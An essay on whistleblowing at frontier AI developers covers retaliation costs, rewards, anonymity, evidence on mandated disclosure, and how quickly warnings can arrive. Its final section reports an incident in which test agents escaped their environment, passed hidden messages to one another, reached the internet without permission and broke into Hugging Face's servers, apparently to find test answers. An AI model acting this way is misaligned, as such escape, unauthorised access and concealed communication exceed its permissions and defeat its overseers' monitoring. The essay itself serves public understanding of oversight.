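A better test of fear would compare similar employees who had more or less to lose. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) does this with unemployment insurance. American states set their own benefits, and when a state raises them, losing a job costs an employee less. The paper found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety when benefits went up. Since states do not raise benefits to encourage whistleblowing, this is good evidence that the cost of dismissal keeps some people quiet. It is less clear how far the finding applies to AI, where a few hundred dollars a week would mean little to an engineer with a fortune in unvested shares.

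Rewards also seem to encourage insiders to report. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, typically 15 to 25 percent. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees can often use this law. In the 2010 fraud study, employees exposed 41 percent of healthcare frauds but only 14 percent of frauds in other industries. The reward may not explain the whole gap, since healthcare fraud may be easier for employees to spot. But Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that also found that rewards make people more likely to report.

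The SEC runs the best-known reward programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In the 2024 financial year the commission received about 24,980 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid 47 people. Even without those two people's tips, anyone who reports mainly for the money is unlikely to be paid.

Money does not seem to be most people's main reason for reporting. Beri and Baker describe an earlier study of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. Although they stood to gain a lot of money, they named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Half of them had health problems caused by the stress, including panic attacks and insomnia.

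### What speaking costs at a frontier developer

Equity makes AI companies different from most employers. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and posted a warning that received more than 115 million views within days, by X's count. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but giving up the Anthropic shares made him more credible because he no longer gained from talking up the company. An employee with a mortgage and four years of unvested shares can less easily afford to speak, even if the company makes no threats.

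Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but was worried about what competition would lead it to do. A public resignation of this kind can draw attention to a general danger, but it gives an authority nothing specific to investigate.

Many researchers are also in the United States on work visas. Someone on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, obtain a different status or leave. Few companies do this kind of work, and many of their employees know one another, so a researcher with a reputation for reporting problems may struggle to find a new sponsor. Laws that bar the old employer from retaliating don't require other companies to hire the researcher.

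There is little good evidence on how many AI workers stay silent about safety concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42 percent cited a fear of being blacklisted and 40 percent a fear of losing equity. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82 percent would include someone who had only let a colleague's inflated benchmark score pass. The reasons are plausible, but the percentages are too weak a basis for designing a law.

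AIWI and Coventry University designed a more careful survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what employees know about raising concerns, what stops them and how their companies evaluate reports. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. To keep out impostors, AIWI checks how respondents were recruited, asks about trivial details that only an insider would know, and removes answers that contradict each other.

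These choices make it safer to answer, but they limit what readers can conclude from the results. People decide whether to take part, so those with a bad experience may be overrepresented, and nobody can calculate what share of all staff hold a given view. The same caution applies to AIWI's preliminary finding that very few insiders trust the government to act on a report.

### What companies promise their staff

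In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit contracts, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written in late 2025, found the policy too general, with little detail on how OpenAI would protect people who used it. Employees' reports also went through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI if a complaint became a lawsuit, so an employee could reasonably wonder whether the lawyers would put the company's interests first.

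Anthropic was about to become the second company to publish a whistleblowing policy. Neither Meta nor Alphabet answered Transformer's questions about whether they would do the same. Another company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company.

Koch also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. This would probably help more than the policy itself, because employees considering a report want to know whether earlier reports led to action and whether the people who made them kept their jobs. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and keep their directors informed, but does not require them to publish these figures. In a small company even the totals might identify someone, so the figures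 would sometimes have to cover several years.

Good internal channels matter because most insiders try them first. At least some AI staff do this. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. A company that handles such reports well learns about problems early, but if it handles them badly, its staff learn to go elsewhere or keep quiet.

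### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

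Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the timing alone does not prove either account. A court could order OpenAI to produce its internal messages and show how it treated others accused of the same thing. But she would first need a law that covered her. SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risks, and concerns about child safety would rarely qualify. California's general statute would help only if she had reported a suspected violation of the law.

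A second dispute followed in the autumn. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job.

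The opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch and two co-authors (2026), gives the other two researchers' accounts. Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes.

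Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Constantin also reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask what the three had shared and why it was a firing offence. Disappearing messages are consistent with leaking secrets, but they are also an ordinary precaution for people who discuss sensitive matters. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

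OpenAI's remaining staff cannot see the evidence, so even if the company's account is entirely correct, many will conclude that talking to outside safety groups is dangerous. The three researchers said they feared this. SB 53 does little to reassure anyone, because its list of people to whom an employee may safely report does not include outside evaluators.

### Protection

Laws against retaliation address the fear of losing a job and have wide support. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take. Depending on the type of risk, 66 to 75 percent agreed that whistleblower protections would reduce it. These figures reflect opinion, and only about six of the experts worked in industry. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure and that companies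 carried it out well, which is hard to achieve.

Protection usually arrives only after the employee has lost the job and spent months or years trying to prove why. Meanwhile, their shares stop vesting and their visa runs out. The unemployment-benefit study suggests that immediate support would help more. A law could require the company to keep paying the employee, and to let their shares vest, until a judge has taken a first look at the case. Beri and Baker also suggest S visas for foreign whistleblowers. Congress created these for people who help with criminal and terrorism investigations, so the rules would have to change to cover someone who reported a danger that involved no lawbreaking.

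Whistleblower protection can also invite weak claims. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could report a safety concern so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. It helps to require that the employee reasonably believe the danger is real, and to let the company show that it had started the disciplinary process before the report.

### Anonymity

Anonymity prevents retaliation rather than compensating people afterward. It also protects them from social pressure and blacklisting, which the law can do little to prevent. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform, and giving the office receiving the reports strong security.

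Anonymous reporting works badly when few people know the secret. If four people attended the meeting in which managers decided to ignore a test result, the company has four suspects and may be able to use access logs to narrow them down to one. Four people in the 30 cases sought anonymity. All of them got it, but two later lost it. An insider who reports anonymously and is then dismissed may also struggle to win a retaliation case, since the employer will say it never knew who made the report.

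Anonymous reports are harder to check. An authority needs to ask follow-up questions, so the reporting channel should let it exchange messages with the insider. The insider could also leave a sealed statement of their identity with a lawyer, to be opened only if the company retaliates. The statement would prove who made the report and when.

### Rewards

Rewards can compensate whistleblowers for lost equity and a damaged career, which protection rarely does in full. Beri and Baker would pay AI whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty, and perhaps a higher one than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent because AI careers are lucrative. They also want penalties large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.

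This is a serious problem for replacing rules with warnings, because a reward set as a percentage of a penalty requires a penalty, and a penalty requires a rule that the company has broken. An insider who reported a lawful danger would receive nothing. Even when a company has broken a rule, the reward may be too small. SB 53 has no reward scheme, but if California paid out 30 percent of the law's maximum $1 million penalty, the whistleblower would get $300,000. At that rate, matching the equity that Kokotajlo risked would take a penalty of nearly $7 million.

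A government could instead pay fixed sums from a public fund for warnings that independent experts confirm. But the experts would have to judge dangers that had not yet caused harm, and a company that fixed the problem quickly might leave them little evidence of it.

The usual objection to rewards is that they attract weak claims. Beri and Baker answer that false reports matter only if they succeed, because a company that expects a penalty whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. That is right about deterrence but ignores the staff time needed to read the reports. They cite estimates that the SEC's programme had only 30 to 50 staff to sift its tips. At the 2024 volume, that is at least 500 tips per person, or at least 220 without the two prolific senders. An AI office would receive far fewer, but each might need days of work by someone who could earn several times as much at an AI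 developer. An urgent warning could easily go unread while staff work through weak claims.

Rewards can also encourage delay if they grow with the penalty, because an insider gains by waiting until the violation gets worse. This would be disastrous for a danger that might become irreversible, so an AI scheme should pay more for early reports and reduce the award for anyone who waited without a good reason. It should probably exclude auditors and others already paid to find problems. Beri and Baker also advise introducing generous rewards gradually, in case companies use them as an excuse to resist audits.

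Some people worry that financial rewards crowd out moral motives. The experiments conflict on this, but the pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could have become rich still said they had acted on principle.

### Independent legal advice

An adviser can tell an insider whether the law covers them, whom to report to and what to leave out. This matters more in AI than in most industries because the rules are unclear. A researcher in California may not know whether they are a covered employee, whether a test result amounts to a catastrophic risk, or whether they may discuss it with METR. Beri and Baker want the whistleblower office to include an advice body that could tell people whether they had reasonable cause to report. A law could go further and treat a favourable written opinion as proof of reasonable cause, so that the insider would not have to guess what a court might decide years later.

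Legal advice costs less than the other three tools, and it should also improve the reports. A lawyer can talk someone out of a weak claim or help them find the document that proves a strong one. But advice does not replace lost income, and cautious lawyers may tell nearly everyone to stay silent, since clients are rarely sued for silence. The adviser therefore needs technical help and should not depend on the companies for money. The law also has to let insiders show the adviser the evidence. Because of the gap in trade-secret immunity, a researcher worried about a lawful danger could take a legal risk just by asking for advice.

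## Making a warning change what a company does

Even if an insider gets good advice, reports a danger without losing their job and sees the story become front-page news, the company may carry on as before. Critics of disclosure object that information is too weak to change a company's behaviour, because it only works if other people act on it, and often nobody does. Governments have required disclosure in other industries for decades, so there is evidence on when this objection is right.

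### From information to action

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 policies that make organisations publish facts about their products or practices. They describe such policies as working in a cycle. Potential users have to receive the information, understand it and change their behaviour. The company then has to notice the change, work out what caused it and decide that responding is worth the cost. Even then, the policy succeeds only if the response reduces the harm lawmakers were worried about.

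Los Angeles County's restaurant grades make each step easy. An inspector scores the restaurant on a 100-point checklist, taking off points for problems such as rodent droppings, and the restaurant displays the resulting A, B or C in its window. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat, know what a C means and can walk to another restaurant nearby. If they do, the owner notices the lost business.

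Information about dangerous chemicals at work is much harder to use. US employers must provide data sheets on the hazardous chemicals in their workplaces, but research cited by Fung and colleagues found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the information in them. Workers who understood the sheets often found it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to buy something safer.

Disclosure can also change behaviour for the worse. After Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, more than half of the surgeons in one survey said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. An AI company could similarly react to an embarrassing warning by running fewer of the tests that might lead to another.

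*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) points out that a rule specifies whether a company must change and often how, and a pollution tax sets the price of each ton it emits. Under disclosure, the company has to guess from other people's reactions whether it needs to change at all, and it may reasonably guess that the criticism will fade.

### The case that disclosure usually fails

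The strongest critics of mandated disclosure are two law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred disclosure laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects from payday loans to dog breeding. They reviewed studies of whether such laws help people make better decisions and concluded that the laws generally do not. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to present them clearly, and people have to read, understand and use them, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements".

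Even a good disclosure can get lost among the others. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes how the federal consumer finance agency tested and improved its mortgage forms until they scored well in experiments. But a borrower signing a mortgage receives at least 50 forms, often totaling more than a hundred pages, and the agency controls only some of them. Each new disclosure takes up some of the attention people might have given to the rest.

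They also worry that disclosure displaces better regulation, because companies prefer it to stricter rules and legislators of all parties can agree to it. This is a serious concern for AI, since most state laws so far mainly require companies to publish information.

Bubb, in *TMI?*, a review of the professors' later book, accepts much of their account of how people ignore forms, but rejects their conclusion that lawmakers should give up on disclosure. He would test which disclosures work, and notes that some are meant to push people in a particular direction and don't depend on careful reading. Another essay in The Regulatory Review offers counterexamples, including company accounts, fuel-economy figures and greenhouse-gas reporting, and suggests that having to produce a report can make a company examine itself. The essay casts doubt on the professors' sweeping conclusion, but it doesn't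 show how well disclosure works because it doesn't measure the effects of any of these policies.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider say they are criticizing the standard, pre-packaged disclosures that laws require businesses to give customers. A warning from an insider is rarer and more specific, and many of the people who most need to read it, such as regulators and journalists, are paid to do so. Their criticism therefore applies better to the safety frameworks and model reports that AI companies publish than to warnings.

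If AI company employees posted alarming threads every week, most people would stop reading them. Vague warnings are easy to ignore too. In 2002 the US government introduced colour-coded terrorism alerts, which showed that the threat had risen but left millions of people unsure what to do about it. Fung and colleagues report that many came to ignore the system.

The professors also argue that experts who advise consumers can do their work without disclosure laws. That may be true of products like toasters, which a consumer magazine can buy and test, but the magazine can't buy an AI model that a company has not released.

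### Factories that report their own pollution

A 1986 law requires many American factories to report each year how many pounds of listed toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. As soon as the requirement began, some large companies promised to cut their releases by as much as 90 percent. Reported pollution fell substantially over the next decade, and federal regulators came to see the inventory as one of their most effective tools.

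Neighbours and home buyers seem to have had little influence on companies' decisions to cut their releases. Fung and colleagues found little evidence that residents put lasting pressure on polluters, and one study they cite found that the reports barely affected house prices. Investors reacted to the first reports, and the share prices of heavy polluters fell, but the reaction did not last. Members of Congress and regulators made more use of the data. Some had wanted stricter pollution laws for over a decade and now had figures to support their case. Companies cut their releases partly to protect their reputations and partly because they expected tougher rules.

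It is unclear how much pollution actually fell. Companies report their own figures, and when Fung and colleagues wrote, nobody audited them systematically. Researchers found errors in the reports on lead and nitric acid. Some companies lowered their totals by changing how they estimated them, and others switched to chemicals that were not necessarily safer. The inventory also measures releases by weight, so a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of something deadly. Fung and colleagues rate the policy as moderately effective, which seems fair.

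AI companies could game their figures in the same ways. If a law required them to publish the number of times a model evaded its controls, a company could improve its record by narrowing its definition of evasion. Outsiders would see only the lower number. An employee who knew about the new definition could expose it, so warnings can make self-reported figures more reliable even where the warnings do little by themselves.

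### Restaurant grades

Fung and colleagues rated the Los Angeles restaurant grades as highly effective, relying heavily on work by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie. In a 2003 study, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, before and after grading began in 1998. They found that grading reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. Restaurants with good grades also earned more, and those with a C earned less.

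The 20 percent figure is not reliable. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the study with more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before grading began, and illness then fell sharply across Southern California in 1998. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent benefit when they ran the same test on neighbouring counties, none of which had changed its grading.

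Ho and colleagues also found that the original study had left out the most common foodborne germ besides salmonella. Because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, a comparison over only a few years can easily find an effect that is not there. Better study designs avoided such false positives, but they could not have detected even a substantial benefit. Ho and colleagues therefore showed that nobody had good evidence that grades prevent illness, which leaves open whether they do.

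In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They reported that admissions in Los Angeles fell clearly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. The second comparison is more informative because the outbreak hit the whole south. Grading in Los Angeles may have improved nearby restaurants too, for instance through chains with branches in several counties, but the results would look much the same if grading had had no effect.

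There is better evidence that diners react to hygiene information when they see it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get another.

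The scores can become less reliable, though. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that Fung, Graham and Weil founded, describes other work by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Grades, like warnings, depend on the people who do the checking.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

*Regulation by Shaming* (Matthew Johnson, 2020) provides the best evidence that publicity changes what companies do. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers it had fined above a cutoff of roughly $40,000. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had committed similar violations, but OSHA usually publicised only those above it. Johnson could therefore separate the effect of the publicity from that of the inspection and the fine.

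Johnson looked at workplaces that had not been fined themselves but might have heard about another workplace's fine. After OSHA issued a press release about a fine, these workplaces complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seemed to be trying to avoid trouble with their own workers.

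This is a large effect from an inexpensive measure, and the study's design is much stronger than a comparison between counties. But OSHA's press releases described violations that its inspectors had already confirmed, and the employers who read them knew that OSHA could inspect and fine them too. The study is therefore excellent evidence that publicity makes rules more effective, but much weaker evidence about the effect of an employee's unconfirmed warning that a company is doing something dangerous but legal.

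### What the successes share

In most of these cases, some organised group could read the information and penalise the company for ignoring it. Mortgage lending is perhaps the clearest example. American banks must publish data on their home loans by race, gender and income. Few borrowers look at the data, but community groups used it to build cases against particular banks and negotiate with them. Regulators also considered a bank's lending record when the bank asked for permission to merge. Banks tended to improve their lending before they applied, and black and other minority borrowers gained better access to mortgages in the 1990s.

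Restaurant customers don't need an organised group because they are avoiding a risk to themselves and can easily go elsewhere. When New York published death rates for heart surgery, patients and insurers hardly used the figures, but some studies found that deaths fell at the worst hospitals. Shame alone may have led those hospitals to improve, though researchers disagree about how much of the improvement was real.

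Fung and colleagues conclude that disclosure works best when people agree on how to measure the problem, users can make better choices, and companies can fix the problem. AI often doesn't meet the first condition, since experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer.

A bigger obstacle is their condition that disclosure suits a problem only if it is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it and letting drivers decide, because some drivers would have kept buying it and children near busy roads would have breathed the lead. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is more like leaded petrol than a dirty restaurant. Fung and colleagues see disclosure as a complement to other kinds of regulation and do not recommend it as a replacement.

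### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

A company can also fight the information. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, examines the history of other industries for lessons.

By the 1950s strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer as a cause, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. The companies responded by funding campaigns to make the science look uncertain. In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, but the warning required on packets from 1966 was a single mild line. The main settlement with the states came only in 1998 and cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

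Oil companies behaved similarly. In 1968 a study commissioned by their trade association warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming quite accurately, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

In both industries, an insider with documents could have shown that the companies did not believe their own public statements. That might have saved years of argument, which is a good reason to protect such people. But the tobacco case shows how little a well-supported public warning can achieve against a rich company. The Surgeon General had far more authority than any employee, and the settlement still came 34 years after his warning.

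The early internet is a more worrying precedent because its security problems were fairly well known. A 1976 article in a computing journal described hundreds of computer crimes and argued that operating systems were very hard to secure because they were so complex. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The press covered it widely and a court convicted the student, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and nobody was responsible for securing the whole network.

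Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but not enough, and that independent experts must be able to check companies' claims. They do not suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. They chose cases in which earlier regulation might have made a difference, so their examples show how disclosure can fail but not how often it does.

### Who can act on a warning about AI

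Customers will leave if a model endangers them, for example by leaking their files, but they have much less reason to leave if it endangers other people. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people at random from a world population of eight billion. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year, which any government should take very seriously. But each customer's risk of dying is only 1 in 8 million a year, and cancelling a subscription would barely reduce it. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society the way they can refuse to smoke.

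Business customers may be more useful in getting a company to act on a warning. The chemical data sheets did little for workers, but manufacturers and their corporate customers found them helpful, and in one early survey 30 percent of employers had switched to safer chemicals. Fear of lawsuits may have been part of the reason. A bank or hospital worried about its own liability could likewise ask an AI developer for its test results before renewing a contract. Governments also buy AI, and they can refuse to buy from a company that does not respond to a warning.

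**Investors** care about a danger if they expect to pay for it through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. But shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the cost. An employee's warning that a model is frighteningly capable may even attract investors, because it is also evidence of the model's abilities. Pension funds that own shares across the whole economy have more reason to worry, since a disaster would hurt their other holdings.

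**Staff** have more power than customers because they are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Johnson's finding that employers feared their workers' reactions supports this. OpenAI also quickly backed down over its exit contracts, which directly affected its staff. Abandoning a profitable model would cost a company far more than either concession, and would also cost its staff, since much of their pay is in shares.

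**Courts** can make a company compensate people it has already harmed. A warning helps those people by proving that the company knew about the danger. Managers who understand this may fix a problem once someone has reported it in writing, though they may also discourage staff from writing things down. Courts are less useful before anyone has been harmed, because a plaintiff generally has to show an injury of their own or an imminent threat of one, and a small risk to everybody rarely counts.

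Officials can do the most to make a company respond to a warning, if they have the power. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, revealed in 2018 that it had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. His disclosure led to several federal inquiries. Facebook kept gaining users, but in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. Wylie's warning cost Facebook so much because the company was already bound by that order.

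### When nobody can order a change

Suppose a developer in California uses an unreleased model to do most of its research. A member of the safety team finds good evidence that the model could escape the company's control, and tells the Attorney General. The company has published a weak safety framework and is following it. It has not lied, and nobody has been hurt.

SB 53 would probably protect the employee, but it does not let the Attorney General order the company to stop using the model. It provides only for fines, and only if the company has broken one of its duties. The state could try an older law, such as public nuisance, but a judge might well refuse. Customers have never used the model, so they can't stop buying it. Investors may want the research to go faster. Other staff could object if they knew, but the law does not protect the employee for telling the press, so they may never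 find out.

Governments can act more easily against a released model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Trump administration's action against Fable showed that it can also block a model when it wants to. But without clear rules, an administration could act against a company it disliked and ignore a worse danger elsewhere.

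Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Competition can also prevent a warning from reducing the risk. If five companies are each cutting their testing to keep up with the others, a warning that makes one of them stop may only send its customers to the other four. OpenAI asked governments for security rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and companies can accept rules that also bind their competitors more easily than they can accept pausing alone.

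The most direct solution is to let a public authority order a short pause once experts have confirmed a warning, and to let the company appeal to a court. A legislature that will not go that far could require a senior executive to sign a public answer to a confirmed warning within a few days, saying what the company will change or why it will change nothing. The signature may matter, because some chief executives said that having to sign their companies' pollution reports made them look at their total toxic releases for the first time. A public answer would also give staff, customers and legislators something definite to criticise, though the company could still refuse to change anything.

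### How much to believe a warning

None of these people should act on every warning, because some will be wrong. An honest employee may misread a test or not know about a safeguard another team added. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a warning is right, and the company will say the employee is mistaken or has a grudge.

A hypothetical example shows why this is hard. Suppose insiders suspect 1,000 problems, of which 50 are real. They report 40 percent of the real problems and 4 percent of the other 950, which produces 20 correct warnings and 38 mistaken ones. Only about 34 percent of the warnings are right, even though insiders are ten times as likely to report a real problem as an imaginary one, because imaginary problems are so much more common.

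A 34 percent chance is still nearly seven times the 5 percent that the authority started with. Whether it is high enough to justify acting depends on what the authority wants to do. Suppose a release would cause $1 billion of damage if the warning is right, and a week's delay would be long enough to find and fix the problem. The delay would prevent an expected $340 million of damage, so it makes sense even if it costs the company $50 million. The same warning would be a poor reason to ban the model permanently.

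Better evidence raises the figure quickly. The table shows the results for the same 1,000 suspected problems if the authority acts only on warnings that meet a further test. In the second row, 80 percent of correct warnings and 20 percent of mistaken ones come with documents that seem to support them. In the third, every problem has a second possible witness, who reports at the same rates as the first. In the last, an expert body confirms 90 percent of correct warnings and 10 percent of mistaken ones.

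| What the authority requires | Warnings that pass | Correct ones | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 58 | 20 | 34% |
| Supporting documents | About 24 | 16 | 68% |
| A second, independent insider | About 10 | 8 | 84% |
| Confirmation by experts | About 22 | 18 | 83% |

Requiring a second insider makes warnings very reliable, but the authority would then act on only 8 of the 50 real problems. That reliability also depends on the two insiders making their mistakes independently. If both relied on the same faulty test, the second report would add almost nothing. An expert check is nearly as reliable and loses only two of the 20 correct warnings, so it is the better requirement if the state can afford it. An authority should ask for documents, which help whoever is checking, but it should not ignore a frightened employee who left without any.

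The share of warnings that are right also depends on the company. If only 1 percent of suspected problems were real, perhaps because the company was unusually careful, about 9 percent of warnings would be right. The public can't easily tell a careful company from a careless one, which is another reason to have someone inspect the company.

Rewards make checking more important. Suppose rewards lead insiders to report 60 percent of real problems, but also double the share of imaginary ones they report, to 8 percent. The number of correct warnings rises from 20 to 30, but the share of all warnings that are correct falls to about 28 percent. An authority with enough experts should welcome that trade-off because it can reject most of the false warnings. Newspaper readers, who can't filter them out, would have good reason to trust each new warning a little less.

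The expert body should therefore publish its verdict whenever it can do so safely, including when it finds that a warning was wrong.

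## Checking whether a warning would arrive in time

A warning that comes after the harm is useless, even if it is correct and experts have confirmed it. Critics of disclosure say the process, from an insider noticing something odd to a company changing course, is too slow for AI. Whether they are right depends on the danger, and designers of a warning system can check roughly by adding up the delays.

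### Adding up the delays

Someone has to notice the danger, raise it inside the company and get advice about reporting it outside. An authority then has to check the claim, and somebody has to respond to it. The warning arrives in time only if all these steps fit between the first sign of danger and the harm.

Suppose an employee notices a problem on the day it appears. The employee gives the company 30 days to deal with it, then spends 14 days finding a lawyer and deciding what to do. An authority takes 21 days to check the report, and the company takes another 30 to respond. The process takes 95 days, so the warning comes too late if the harm occurs within three months. The table compares this process with a much faster one.

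| Delay | Ordinary process | Fast channel | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | 0 days | 0 days | Nothing in the channel |
| Raising it in the company | 30 days | 0 days | Freedom to tell the company and the authority on the same day |
| Taking advice | 14 days | 2 days | Advisers on call who already know the law and the technology |
| Checking | 21 days | 7 days | Experts on staff with access to the company's records |
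| Response | 30 days | 1 day | A legal power to order a short pause |
| Total | 95 days | 10 days | |

Whistleblower protection alone would save only the first 30 days, by letting the employee go straight to the authority. The advisers and experts need funding in advance, and the one-day response needs a law that lets someone give the company orders. The fast channel therefore relies on the kind of government power that supporters of full replacement hope to avoid.

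A fast channel also can't make anyone notice a danger sooner. If staff take 60 days to realise that something is wrong, the fast process takes 70 days instead of 10. It doesn't speed up the repair either, which may take months after a pause begins. Experts will also make more mistakes if they have one week to check a claim instead of three, so a fast check can justify only a short pause.

If a danger has a 1 percent chance of causing harm on any given day, the 95-day process would finish before the harm about 38 percent of the time, and the 10-day process about 90 percent. An insider may therefore have good reason to hurry even though nobody knows in advance when the harm will come.

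### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for answers to the test. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. The last column counts days from July 11, when the breach of Hugging Face began.

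| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An AI agent leaves a message for other agents in OpenAI's internal software | 60 before |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices such behaviour | 46 before |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide not to stop the test | 14 before |
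| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents disrupt an internal service | 6 before |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 after |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | 5 after |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its models to the attack | 8–9 after |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its first public statement | 10 after |
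| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report | 46 after |

The trouble may have started slightly earlier. OpenAI staff at a security conference on August 5 traced it to a test on May 7, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Researchers who reviewed the agents' activity told Reuters that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used leaked Hugging Face credentials that month but said it had no evidence connecting this activity to the July breach.

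*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times investigation of September 29, based on emails the newspaper had seen. Months before the breach, two employees had raised a more general concern with top executives, telling them that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

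The Times passage gives no exact date for the emails and does not show that either employee knew about the agents' messages. They warned about weak monitoring in general, but they accurately described a problem that OpenAI later spent a lot of money fixing.

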